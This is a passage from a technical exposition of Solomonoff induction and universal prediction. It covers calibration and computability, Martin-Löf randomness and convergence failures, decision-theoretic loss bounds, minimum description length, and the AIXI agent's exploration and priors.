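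Computability is a more serious obstacle. Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra built a randomised forecaster that is calibrated on any given list of selection rules. But V'yugin (2008) proves in *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* that no computable forecaster that randomises based on past outcomes is calibrated on every computable rule. He describes a random generator that prints an infinite sequence on which every such forecaster fails, with probability as close to one as we like. For each forecaster, some computable rule selects days on which the total discrepancy, divided by the number of all days so far, is about 1/16 or more infinitely often.

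The construction works only if the generator has some chance of getting stuck and printing only a finite sequence. If it always printed an infinite sequence, its probabilities would form a computable measure, and by Dawid's theorem the forecasts from that measure would be calibrated.

### Is failure typical?

Mark Schervish showed that uncountably many sequences defeat all computable forecasters, and concluded that failure is as normal as success. Dawid replied that every computable Bayesian assigns probability zero to the set of such sequences. Belot answered that most sequences are in this set if one measures size by topology instead of probability.

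We can explain the topological notion with a game. Two players take turns adding finite strings of any length to a growing sequence. A set of sequences is typical if the second player has a strategy that guarantees that the resulting infinite sequence is in the set. To make a forecaster fail, the second player adds a string on each turn that contradicts every forecast and is long enough to bring the mean discrepancy up to at least 0.25 on the low-forecast days or down to at most −0.25 on the others. This is possible however long the sequence already is. One of the two must happen on infinitely many turns, so the forecaster is not calibrated. There are only countably many computable forecasters, so they all fail on a typical sequence.

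Belot sees this as a problem for the view that rational people must have Bayesian probabilities, because that view requires them to be certain they will succeed at a task where success is rare.

But the same game makes other strange behaviour typical. The second player can add enough 0s on one turn to push the frequency of 1s below 0.1, and enough 1s on the next to push it above 0.9. A typical sequence therefore has no limiting frequency of 1s. Nobody expects this from a long run of coin tosses, so topology is a poor guide to what will happen. Belot's result is better read as showing that a Bayesian's certainty comes entirely from the prior, with no independent support from the space of possible sequences.

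### Random sequences

Dawid's theorem shows that forecasts are calibrated with probability one, but it does not identify the sequences on which they are calibrated. Martin-Löf's 1966 definition of a random sequence makes this result more precise. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) explains the definition in terms of tests. A test for a computable measure μ is a program that lists finite strings at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sequences that begin with a string listed at level n must have total probability at most 2⁻ⁿ under μ. A sequence fails the test if it begins with a listed string at every level, and it is Martin-Löf random for μ if it fails no test. For a fair coin, one test lists the string of n zeros at level n, so the all-zero sequence fails it.

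Levin found an equivalent definition that uses M. A sequence is random for μ if there is a constant c such that, for every initial part x of the sequence,

M(x) ≤ c · μ(x).

A sequence is random with respect to μ if, for some constant c, M's total log loss never falls more than log₂ c bits below μ's. The all-zero sequence is not random with respect to the fair coin, because M's total loss stays bounded while the coin's grows by one bit per symbol. If μ generates the data, the probability that M's loss ever falls more than b bits below μ's is at most 2⁻ᵇ, which is less than one in a thousand for 10 bits. A sequence drawn from μ is therefore random with probability one.

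The forecasts of μ are calibrated on every sequence that is random for μ. To prove this, suppose that a computable rule selects days whose mean discrepancy is at least some fixed ε > 0 infinitely often. (The negative case is similar.) Let η = ε/2, and define a measure ν that makes the same forecasts as μ on all other days. On selected days, ν multiplies μ's probability p of a 1 by 1 + η(1 − p), and μ's probability of a 0 by 1 − ηp. The new probabilities still sum to one.

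If the mean discrepancy over N selected days is at least ε, the rival's total advantage over μ is at least ηεN − η²N = ε²N/4 nats, because ln(1 + r) ≥ r − r² for small r. For ε = 0.1 and N = 10,000, that is 25 nats, or 36 bits. By domination, M does at most a constant number of bits worse than ν. Since ν's advantage over μ grows without limit, M's does too, and the sequence is not random.

Randomness is a stronger condition than calibration. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that, for any countable list of selection rules, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s whose frequency of 1s tends to one half under every rule, but whose overall frequency of 1s approaches one half without ever falling below it. A fair coin would produce such a sequence with probability zero.

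### Does M converge on every random sequence?

If a computable source generates the data, then by Solomonoff's theorem M's forecasts converge to the source's with probability one. Sterkenburg calls this property universal reliability. Since the difference between the forecasts tends to zero, its average over any infinite selection of days does too. So if the source's forecasts are calibrated on the days that a selection rule picks, M's normalised forecasts are also calibrated on those days.

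The convergence can be slow on selected days. For a source of 1,000 bits, the earlier bound on the expected sum of squared errors is about 347, ignoring the constant. The expected average error over a fixed choice of N days is therefore at most √(347/N), which is about 0.02 for a million days and 0.19 for 10,000. For a few hundred days, the bound is too loose to be informative.

Convergence with probability one also allows exceptions. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, asked whether any random sequence is among them, and offered a 128-euro prize for the answer. The question was natural because M itself can define which sequences are random. A textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi had stated that M converges on every random sequence, but the proof assumed that M(x)/μ(x) tends to a limit whenever it stays bounded, which nobody had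 shown.

Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, proved that at least some versions of M fail. They build a sequence α one symbol at a time. After the first n − 1 symbols, x, they add a 0 if M(x0) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ and a 1 otherwise. In the second case, M(x1) is at most M(x) − M(x0), which is less than 2^(−(n−1)) − 2⁻ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ. M therefore never gives any initial segment of α more probability than a fair coin does, so α is random for a fair coin.

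Next, they define ν(x) as the probability that a sequence of fair coin flips starts with x and comes before α in dictionary order. A program can approximate ν from below, because its estimate of α only moves later in dictionary order as the approximations to M improve. When the next two symbols of α are 0 and then 1, ν gives the 0 conditional probability 1, because any sequence that matches α up to that point and then has a 1 comes after α.

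A mixture with weight 8/9 on ν and 1/9 on M is universal because it contains M. At each of these points it gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, although the true probability is 1/2. The points make up a fixed share of all positions, so the forecasts never converge. Normalisation doesn't help, because it can only raise the probability of the 0. Since α is random, the mixture can't have a much lower total log loss than the fair coin, so its gains at these points must be offset by losses elsewhere.

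*On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves that every universal mixture fails to converge on some random sequence. The previous result had left open whether a well-chosen mixture could converge on all of them, which would have been a good reason to prefer it.

A simpler version of their result, that M's forecasts for 0 and 1 can't both tend to one half along α, has a short proof. It builds α from M as before and defines ν(x) as M(x), except that ν is zero on strings that contain a 1 where the construction has not found M(x0) to be above 2⁻ⁿ. This ν is lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the mixture with some weight w, and it equals M along α, so its share of the mixture stays at w. Wherever the next symbol of α is 0, ν loses all the probability that M assigns to a 1, so M's forecasts for the two symbols add up to at most 1 − w · M(1 | x). The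 fair coin also keeps a fixed share of the mixture on α, so M(1 | x) stays above some positive number. M therefore loses at least a fixed share of its probability at every 0 in α, which prevents both forecasts from tending to one half. A longer proof shows that M's forecasts for the symbols that actually occur don't tend to one half either.

Saarinen extended the first result, and the short version of the second, from fair coins to computable measures whose forecasts all stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

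We can avoid these failures by requiring convergence on fewer sequences or by using a different predictor. K. Miyabe showed that every universal semimeasure converges on sequences that are random even relative to an oracle for the halting problem. Hutter and Muchnik built a lower semicomputable predictor W that converges on every random sequence for every computable measure. W mixes measures with functions that are almost measures up to some length and zero on longer strings. It doesn't dominate all lower semicomputable semimeasures, so M's general regret bound doesn't apply to it. Lattimore and Hutter note that nobody knows how fast W converges.

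The failures hardly matter for forecasting, because the sequences on which they happen have total probability zero and constructing α requires the uncomputable values of M. But the failures show that we cannot strengthen "with probability one" to "on every random sequence" in Solomonoff's theorem.

### Rules that govern only some of the bits

Suppose the data come in pairs of equal bits, such as 00 11 11 00 11, where the first bit of each pair can be anything. The second bit of each pair soon becomes easy to predict. But if the first bits don't come from any computable source, neither does the whole sequence, and Solomonoff's theorem doesn't apply.

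*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) points out that many learning tasks have this form. Someone who trains a program to recognise handwritten characters shows it an image, then the correct label, then another image, and so on. The labels may follow a simple rule even if no simple process generates the images. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling colour films from black-and-white ones, which a short program might do even though any realistic probability measure over films would be very complex.

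Domination doesn't determine whether M learns such rules. The mixture contains a program that tosses a coin for the first bit of each pair and then copies it, so M's total loss is at most a constant larger than that program's. But if the first bits have some structure, M's loss could be much lower than the program's on those bits and higher by the same amount on the second bits without breaking the bound.

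Let f be a computable function that takes the data so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. Lattimore and colleagues proved that if f predicts infinitely often and is always right when it does, the normalised probability of the correct bit tends to one on the occasions when f predicts.

The proof compares M with m(x) = 2^(−K(x)), the corresponding weight for finished strings. Let x be the data before a prediction, b the correct bit and b′ the wrong one. Any program that prints xb′ first breaks the rule at the last bit. If we modify the program to halt at the first violation, it becomes a program for the finished string xb′, so M(xb′) is at most a constant times m(xb′). A short instruction to flip the last bit turns xb′ into xb, so m(xb′) is at most a constant times m(xb). The normalised probability of the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times m(xb)/M(xb).

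The last step is a lemma that m(x)/M(x) tends to zero along every infinite sequence. For example, M gives a run of n zeros at least some fixed probability, but m gives it only about 2^(−K(n)), because a program for a finished string must also specify where to stop. Lattimore and colleagues took the lemma from an unpublished proof. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, but their own bounds, published in October 2026, imply the same convergence without it.

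The function f must give an answer, even if only to abstain, at every point of the actual sequence. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for functions that abstain by running forever. Such a function could predict every 1 in a sequence that marks halting programs with 1, by running each program and answering 1 if it halts.

### Why normalisation matters here

Without normalisation, M can fail even on pairs of equal bits. To show this, Lattimore and colleagues construct strings after which M loses nearly all its probability. They choose a number n and start with the empty string. Whenever an approximation to M gives one continuation a probability above 2⁻ⁿ, they extend the string with the other bit. Each extension excludes more than 2⁻ⁿ of probability, so the process must end at some string z, where M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2⁻ⁿ. But M(z) is at least a constant times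 2^(−K(n)), because a program needs only n to carry out the process. If n is 100 and takes 15 bits to describe, M loses all but a fraction of about 2⁻⁸⁴ of the probability at z, ignoring constants.

They then join such strings into an infinite sequence and write every bit twice. The result obeys the rule, but at infinitely many second bits M gives a substantial probability to the data stopping, so its probability for the correct bit doesn't tend to one. The probability of the wrong bit still tends to zero, while the probability of the correct bit stays above a fixed positive level. Guessing the more probable bit will therefore eventually always be right, with or without normalisation. Normalisation doesn't make the forecasts harder to compute, since both versions are only limit-computable.

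### How fast does M learn the rule?

On a fully computable sequence, the sum of M's errors is bounded. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether something similar holds for rules that fix only some bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that it doesn't. Even for a rule as simple as "every second bit is 0", there are arbitrarily long strings of N bits on which the errors at the fixed bits add up to at least a constant times

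log N / (log log N)².

This grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 10 when N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

The sum of the squared errors stays bounded. This can happen even when the sum of the errors is infinite. For example, errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum, but their squares add up to about 1.64. For a rule with a k-bit program, the bound on the sum of squares is a constant times k⁴ · 4ᵏ, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the exponential growth in k is necessary.

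The proof is a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice assigns weights to strings, and each weight represents the probability that M gives to breaking the rule at that string. Bob builds a semimeasure B and tries to keep Alice's weights small compared with his own probabilities. When Alice's weights become too large at many points along one sequence, Bob adds just enough probability along that sequence to correct one of them. The added probability also passes through all the earlier points, so each correction improves the ratio at many points, and Bob never needs a total probability above one. M dominates B, so Bob's guarantee carries over to M. The constant in the domination inequality is roughly 2⁻ᵏ because Bob's strategy depends on the rule, and squaring this constant leads to the factor 4ᵏ.

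The bound is much smaller for classifiers that run within a fixed computable time limit. The data alternate between inputs, which can be any strings, and one-bit labels that a k-bit program computes from them. The sum of squared errors on the labels is at most k³ (log k)⁴ times a constant that depends on the time limit. Ignoring constants, this is about 3 million for k = 20, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁷ from the general bound.

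The improvement comes from a single strategy that works for every classifier of up to k bits, so Bob needs to know only k, not which classifier is correct. He predicts each label by majority vote among the remaining classifiers. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of those classifiers drop out, so he makes at most about k mistakes.

The sum of the unsquared errors can still diverge for classifiers, even for one that labels every input 0. Bauwens and Kuznetsov attribute a way to avoid this to earlier work on online semimeasures, which give probabilities to the labels but treat the inputs as given. A universal online semimeasure can't offset losses on the labels with gains on the inputs, because it never predicts the inputs. Domination then applies to the labels alone, and the errors on them sum to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, however complex the inputs are. Hutter's theoretical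 agent AIXI uses a mixture of this kind, with its own actions as the inputs.

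## Turning probabilities into a forecast or a choice

M gives probabilities, but someone who has to act must pick one option. The simplest decisions are those that don't affect what happens next. Taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather, for example. (Decisions that do change later observations call for planning, which the next section covers.)

### The option with the lowest expected loss

Let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from choosing option y when the next symbol turns out to be a. After the data x, the rule is to choose the option y that minimises

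Σ M(a | x) · ℓ(a, y), summed over the possible next symbols a.

The rationality axioms in the second section lead to the same rule, with rewards in place of losses.

Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 in sun and 0.3 in rain, and the sunglasses have a loss of 0 in sun and 1 in rain. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2p for the umbrella and p for the sunglasses. The umbrella is better whenever p is above 1/8, so it is often the right choice even when rain is unlikely.

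In the toy mixture, after the data 0000, the next bit is 0 with probability 34/37, or about 0.92. Suppose that wrongly guessing 0 incurs a loss of 20 and wrongly guessing 1 incurs a loss of 1. Guessing 0 has an expected loss of 20 × 3/37, or about 1.62, and guessing 1 has an expected loss of 34/37, or about 0.92. The rule therefore selects 1, as it does with these losses whenever the probability of a 1 is above 1/21. Normalising M does not change the choice, because it multiplies both expected losses by the same factor.

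Sometimes the option is a number between 0 and 1, as when a forecaster has to publish a figure. The best figure depends on how the forecaster is scored. In the toy mixture, the probability of a 1 after 0000 is 3/37, and the best figures for different scoring rules are as follows.

| Penalty | Best figure to report |
| --- | --- |
| Absolute error | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.08 |
| Cubed error | 0.23 |
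| Log loss | 0.08 |

Under squared error and log loss, forecasters do best by reporting the probability they actually hold. Absolute error rewards them for rounding it to 0 or 1.

### What not knowing the source costs

Compare someone who uses M with someone who knows the true source μ and applies the same rule. Even the informed person loses something, because the source may be random. Let L be that person's total expected loss over n steps, with each loss rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, proved that the expected extra loss from using M is at most

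D + √(4LD + D²) ≤ 2D + 2√(LD),

where D is M's expected extra log loss over the same n steps, measured in nats. By domination, D is at most K(μ) · ln 2.

For a source of 100 bits, D is at most 69.3. If the unavoidable loss L is 10,000, the first expression limits the extra loss to 1,736, about 17% of L, and the looser second expression limits it to 1,804. If L is a million, the extra loss is at most about 16,720, less than 2% of L. If the informed person loses nothing, the extra loss is at most 139.

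The square root appears because small forecasting errors affect decisions much more than they affect log loss. If the true probability is near one half and the forecast misses it by 0.01, the extra log loss is only about 0.0002 nats, but the extra loss from a wrong choice can be as large as 0.02. In general, an error of size e adds about 2e² to log loss and up to 2e to the loss from decisions. A fixed total of D nats of extra log loss therefore allows the most extra decision loss when it is spread evenly over many steps. Over n steps, the extra decision loss can reach √(2nD), which is an earlier bound by Neri Merhav and Meir Feder.

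Hutter's bound replaces the number of steps with the unavoidable loss. At each step, let l be the informed person's expected loss and d be M's expected extra log loss. Hutter shows that for any positive number A, the expected loss from using M is at most

(1 + A) · l + (2 + 1/A) · d.

Adding up the steps gives a total extra loss of at most A · L + D/A + 2D. A smaller A reduces the first term but increases the second. The bound is smallest at A = √(D/L), where the first two terms both equal √(LD), and this gives the looser form of the bound. In the example, A is about 0.083, the first two terms are about 833 each, and 2D is 139.

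Hutter's bound helps most when unavoidable losses are rare. If the informed person loses 10,000 over a million steps, Merhav and Feder's bound is about 11,800, compared with Hutter's 1,736. If the same loss occurs over only 20,000 steps, Merhav and Feder's bound is 1,665, slightly better than Hutter's.

### When the square root is unavoidable

Hutter also shows that the square root can't be removed without further assumptions. Suppose there are 10,000 coins, each of which lands on its favoured side 51% of the time, and the task is to guess one toss of each. The favoured sides can form any list of 10,000 bits, and the mixture gives every list the same weight. Someone who knows the list can expect to make 4,900 errors. Tossing one coin reveals nothing about the next, so the mixture forecasts one half every time. If it breaks ties by guessing 0 and every coin favours 1, its expected number of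 errors is 5,100. D is about 2 nats in this case, so the bound allows about 200 extra errors, which matches the difference between 5,100 and 4,900. For every deterministic method, there is a list on which the expected number of errors is at least 5,000.

The extra loss stays finite if the true probabilities stay a fixed distance away from the threshold at which the best choice changes. Suppose each wrong guess adds a loss of 1, so the threshold is 0.5, and the true probability of a 1 is always below 0.2 or above 0.8. Then M can make the wrong choice only if its forecast is off by more than 0.3. For a 100-bit source, the expected number of extra errors is at most 770 by Hutter's argument, however long the sequence runs. If the true probability is exactly at the threshold, M's choice may differ forever from the choice based on the true probability, but both options then have the same expected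 loss.

Hutter applies the loss bound to a betting game. A dealer has two dice, one with four white faces and two black, the other with four black and two white. A hidden rule determines which die the dealer throws, such as whether the next digit of π is a 7. Players pay $3 to bet on a colour and get $5 back if they are right. Someone who knows the rule wins two bets in three on average and makes about 33 cents per throw. For someone who uses M, the bound guarantees an expected overall profit after about 229 throws per bit of the source's complexity, or about 23,000 throws for 100 bits. This takes many throws because the average profit of 33 cents is small compared with the $5 difference between winning and losing a bet.

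These bounds concern expected loss when a source in the mixture generates the data. As the second section explained, an adversary who knows M can make M's guesses wrong every time. A separate field, prediction with expert advice, gives guarantees for every sequence. Its methods combine the forecasts of a finite set of N experts and measure loss as absolute error. Hutter quotes a bound by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues of 2.8 ln N + 4√(L ln N) on the extra loss compared with the best expert, whose loss is L. With 2¹⁰⁰ experts and a best loss of 10,000, the bound is about 3,500, roughly twice Hutter's figure. But it holds even against an adversary, because these methods can predict a value near one half where M's rule would predict 0 or 1.

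### Pareto optimality

Hutter proves that M's choices are also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other method has an expected loss at least as low under every hypothesis in the mixture and lower under at least one. If such a method existed, its average expected loss, weighted as in the mixture, would be lower than M's, because every hypothesis has positive weight. That is impossible, because M's rule minimises this average.

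Pareto optimality excludes very little, and Hutter calls it "sort of a minimal demand". After 0000, both guesses in the toy example are Pareto optimal, because guessing 0 is better if program A is right and guessing 1 is better if B is right. Pareto optimality would rule out accepting a loss of 25 to avoid guessing, since a wrong guess never loses more than 20. It also can't be used to choose between reference machines. Choices based on the altered toy machine, which forecast another 0 with probability 0.02, are Pareto optimal too, as are choices based on any mixture that gives all the hypotheses positive weight.

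The same averaging argument also limits how much a change of method can reduce expected loss under one hypothesis by increasing it under another. In the toy mixture, A has 32 times the weight of B. If a change adds one unit of expected loss under B and none under the other hypotheses, it can reduce expected loss under A by at most 1/32 of a unit. A change that adds one unit under A alone can reduce the loss under B by up to 32 units. These limits are ratios of prior weights, so anyone who disputes the weights has no reason to accept them.

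Hutter offers an argument for the weights 2^(−K). A larger weight on the true source gives a smaller loss bound, but the weights can't sum to more than one, so giving more weight to one source leaves less for the others. If a short program can approximate another set of weights v from below, then for every source ν, K(ν) is at most −log₂ v(ν) plus a constant that depends on the program's length. Switching from v to 2^(−K) therefore adds at most a constant to the bound on D, whichever source is true.

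Hutter concedes that this is partly circular, because restricting the comparison to weights with short programs already uses Occam's razor. The constant's size also matters. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, considers 100, and perhaps even 2³⁰, a reasonable size for such constants. An extra 100 bits would raise the bound in the earlier example from 1,736 to about 2,500, which is tolerable, but an extra 2³⁰ bits would make the bound useless until the unavoidable losses reached the billions.

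*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* concludes from results such as the loss bound that, computational issues aside, sequence prediction "has been solved in a universal way". If the constants are large, the bound gives little support to that conclusion for any sequence of practical length.

### Acting on the single best hypothesis

People often pick one theory and act on it instead of averaging over many. In *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Li and Vitanyi (1992) trace averaging to Epicurus, who wanted to keep every theory that fits the facts, and picking one to Occam, who wanted the simplest. Epicurus's follower Lucretius imagined seeing a dead man from too far away to tell whether he died by sword, cold, illness or poison, and recommended listing all of these causes. This is also sound advice for decisions, because whether to go closer may depend on the probability of illness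 even if the sword is the most likely cause.

Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is the best-known formal method for picking one hypothesis. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had proposed a closely related method in 1968, which became known as minimum message length. In its two-part form, the method chooses the hypothesis ν that minimises

−log₂ w − log₂ ν(x),

where w is the weight of ν. As in the fourth section, the two terms are the bits for the hypothesis and the bits for the data given the hypothesis. Li and Vitanyi present the method as a computable approximation to Solomonoff's, since people can measure the length of a hypothesis in a practical code instead of using K.

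For the data 0000, the toy programs compare as follows.

| Program | Bits for the program | Bits for the data | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (all zeros) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B (0000, then 1s) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| C (fair coin) | 3 | 4 | 7 |

A has the shortest total, and it gives another 0 a probability of 1. Guessing 0 now has an expected loss of zero, so the choice changes from 1 to 0. Raising the loss for a wrong 0 from 20 to a million would make no difference, because A gives a 1 zero probability. This is a serious defect in a decision rule, because the less probable hypotheses matter most when one kind of mistake causes a very large loss, and this rule ignores them.

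Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, call this the static version because it chooses one hypothesis and uses that hypothesis's forecast. They note that, strictly speaking, it selects the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, and that some statisticians reserve the name minimum description length for more refined codes. They also study a dynamic version, which finds the best hypothesis separately for each possible continuation. In the toy mixture, the best program for 00000 is A, with 32 units of weight, and the best for 00001 is C, with 2. Normalising these weights gives a probability of 2/34, or about 0.06, for a 1. This is just above the threshold of 1/21, so the dynamic version guesses 1, as the full mixture does. The dynamic version takes more computing than the static one because it repeats the search for every continuation.

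### How much worse can one hypothesis do?

Poland and Hutter prove that if the true source is in the class of hypotheses, the forecasts of both the static and dynamic versions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. But they can converge far more slowly than the mixture's forecasts. If the true source has weight w, the mixture's expected squared errors, summed over both symbols and all steps, total at most ln(1/w) by Solomonoff's theorem. The bound for the dynamic version is 1/w + ln(1/w), and the bound for the static version is proportional to 1/w. If w is 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the source, the mixture's bound grows linearly with K, while the bound for the single best hypothesis grows exponentially. For a 20-bit source, the two bounds are about 14 and about a million.

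One of their examples shows that the dynamic version can come within a constant factor of its bound. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses with equal weights, and the data are all 1s. One hypothesis predicts 1s forever. Each of the others predicts a switch to 0s at a different one of the first 1,023 symbols. At each of these steps, one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0 and all the rest predict a 1. The dynamic version compares only the best hypothesis for each continuation. These have equal weight, so it forecasts one half at all 1,023 steps and loses 1,023 bits. The mixture counts all the hypotheses on each side, so it initially gives a 0 a probability of 1/1,024, and it loses 10 bits in total. The static version can do even worse if it breaks ties badly, because at every step it picks the hypothesis that is about to fail, and so makes 1,023 wrong guesses.

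The equal weights make this example somewhat artificial. Under the weights 2^(−K), "1s forever" would have a shorter program than most of the hypotheses with a switch, so the static version would usually select it. But *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) shows that the exponential bound is sharp even for some classes that contain only coins with fixed biases, which involve no switches.

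The rule does well when the leading hypotheses make similar forecasts. Poland and Hutter cite results by Andrew Barron, Thomas Cover and Rissanen for independent draws from a fixed distribution and for smooth families of models. In these cases, with a reasonable prior, the best single hypothesis predicts about as well as the mixture, and the total error of both grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. For example, after 1,000 tosses of a coin, the biases that still fit the data well lie within a few percentage points of each other, so choosing the best one or averaging them gives nearly the same forecast. In the toy mixture, by contrast, A and B fit the data equally well but make opposite predictions.

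The contrast is also weaker if the hypotheses include mixtures. M is lower semicomputable, so it is one of the hypotheses in its own mixture. Poland and Hutter point out that the shortest two-part description of any data x is therefore at most a constant number of bits longer than −log₂ M(x). The single best hypothesis could in principle be M itself, but this bound applies only to the total description length, not to the error at each step.

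Averaging is the safer basis for a decision, but a single hypothesis has practical advantages. It takes less computation to use, and Poland and Hutter observe that much of machine learning works this way. People train a model with a penalty for complexity, then make all their predictions with it. People can also state, teach and try to refute a single hypothesis. The next symbol could disprove the claim that the sequence is all 0s, but neither a 0 nor a 1 would refute a forecast of 0.92, which blends that claim with a change of pattern and a series of coin flips.

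Li and Vitanyi distinguish between accepting a proposition and changing one's degree of belief in it, and people can use a different method for each. A scientist can publish A as the leading theory, with a probability of 86%, and still guess 1 when wrongly guessing 0 carries a loss of 20.

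## Choosing actions in an unknown environment

A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained no matter what they predicted, but someone who chooses between two jobs learns only how the chosen one turns out, and the choice also affects which jobs they can get later. When actions affect later observations, an agent has to plan ahead and may have to give up some reward to learn something useful. Hutter's AIXI agent, introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction to this problem.

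### Environments, policies and discounting

At each step the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a percept e, made up of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. The history h is the list of all earlier actions and percepts. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each percept after the history h and the action a. A policy π gives the probability of each action after each history.

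*Universal Intelligence* (2007) illustrates this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, guessing one head wins half the time and each of the other guesses wins a quarter of the time. A more careful policy is to count the heads and switch guesses if the coins seem biased.

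An endless series of rewards can add up to infinity, so a discount function gives the reward at step t a weight γₜ, with weights that have a finite sum. The most common choice is geometric discounting, where each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. With a fraction of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 if it is ten steps away and 0.004 if a hundred steps away, so the agent plans about 20 steps ahead. With weights of 1/t², the agent plans further ahead as it gets older. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from now on, divided by the sum of the remaining weights, so it lies between 0 and 1.

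### AIXI's formula

AIXI does not know the true environment, so it uses a universal mixture over environments:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w_ν · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ).

The sum runs over all lower semicomputable environments, and the weight w_ν is 2^(−K(ν)). We can also get such a mixture by writing the actions on a second input tape of the reference machine and filling the program tape with coin flips. Updating works as before, except that the agent's actions are not evidence. Each environment's weight changes according to the probability it assigned to the percepts, given the actions.

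Let W(h) be the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that the agent can still get after the history h. Then

W(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) · (γₜ r + W(hae)), summed over all percepts e,

where t is the coming step and hae is the history extended by a and e. AIXI takes an action that attains this maximum. The factor ξ(e | h, a) is the mixture's forecast of the next percept. The first term in the brackets is the immediate reward, and the second is the best the agent can expect afterwards. W(hae) contains a maximum of its own, so the full formula alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts. This order matters, because the agent will see each percept before it has to choose its next action.

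If the agent has a last step m, W is zero after that step, and we can work backwards from there. Otherwise we take the limit as m grows. Lost probability adds nothing to the sum, as if rewards stopped. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the formula to utilities other than reward.

### Paying for information

Suppose an agent acts for two steps, going left or right at each, and both steps have weight 1. The environment is either A, which has a 4-bit program, or B, which has a 5-bit program, so their shares of the prior are 2/3 and 1/3. At the first step, going left earns 0.2 and reveals nothing, while going right earns nothing but reveals which environment the agent is in. At the second step, the agent earns 1 for going left in A or right in B, and nothing otherwise.

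| First action | Reward at step 1 | Best expected reward at step 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.2 | 2/3 | 0.87 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After going left, the agent still has odds of 2 to 1 for A, so its best second action is left again, which succeeds with probability 2/3. After going right, it reads the sign and always picks the correct action. AIXI therefore goes right first. An agent that used the rule from the previous section and looked only at the next reward would go left.

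The agent explores here because the information adds 1/3 of a unit to its expected reward, and it gives up only 0.2 to get it. The formula contains no separate instruction to explore. If the reward at the second step had a weight below 0.6, the information would add less than 0.2, and the agent would go left.

The agent's choice also depends on the reference machine. On a machine where A's program takes 2 bits and B's still takes 5, A has 8/9 of the prior. Going left first is then worth 0.2 + 0.89 = 1.09, so the agent never reads the sign. If the real environment is B, it earns 0.2 in total when it could have earned 1.

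### What the agent learns about untried actions

AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour. If we fix the policy, the percepts form a random sequence and ξ dominates the true environment, so the predictions converge as in Solomonoff's theorem. In particular, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability one.

This convergence doesn't cover actions that the agent stops taking. Suppose two environments assign the same probabilities to everything that follows from going left, but different probabilities to what follows from going right. If the agent always goes left, both environments give its data the same probability, so their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds. The agent makes no wrong forecasts and gets no evidence that going right would have been worse. As *AIXIjs* (2017) points out, a passive learner can overcome any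 bias in a universal prior with enough data, but an agent that chooses its own data may not.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of a Bayesian agent that stops exploring. Action 0 always earns 1/2. Action 1 earns 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from that step on, but with prior probability 1/2 the change never happens. The remaining probability is spread over the values of i, with 1/4 on i = 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at step 0 has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

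Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and earns nothing. The probability that the change never comes is now 102/103, and it stays there while the agent takes action 0, which reveals nothing about i. Another attempt would have a value of at most 0.46, so the agent never tries action 1 again. If the change comes at step 200, the agent earns half of what it could have earned from then on. Given its prior, the agent still made no mistake, because it had less than a 1% chance of gaining anything from further attempts.

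### The dogmatic prior

A bad prior can do much more damage than this. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any computable policy π, some universal mixture, used as the prior, makes AIXI follow π as long as π's expected future reward is not very low.

They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define a new environment ν. As long as the agent acts as π would, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first departure from π, ν pays nothing forever. The new mixture is

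ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. This is a universal mixture too, because it still gives every environment a positive weight.

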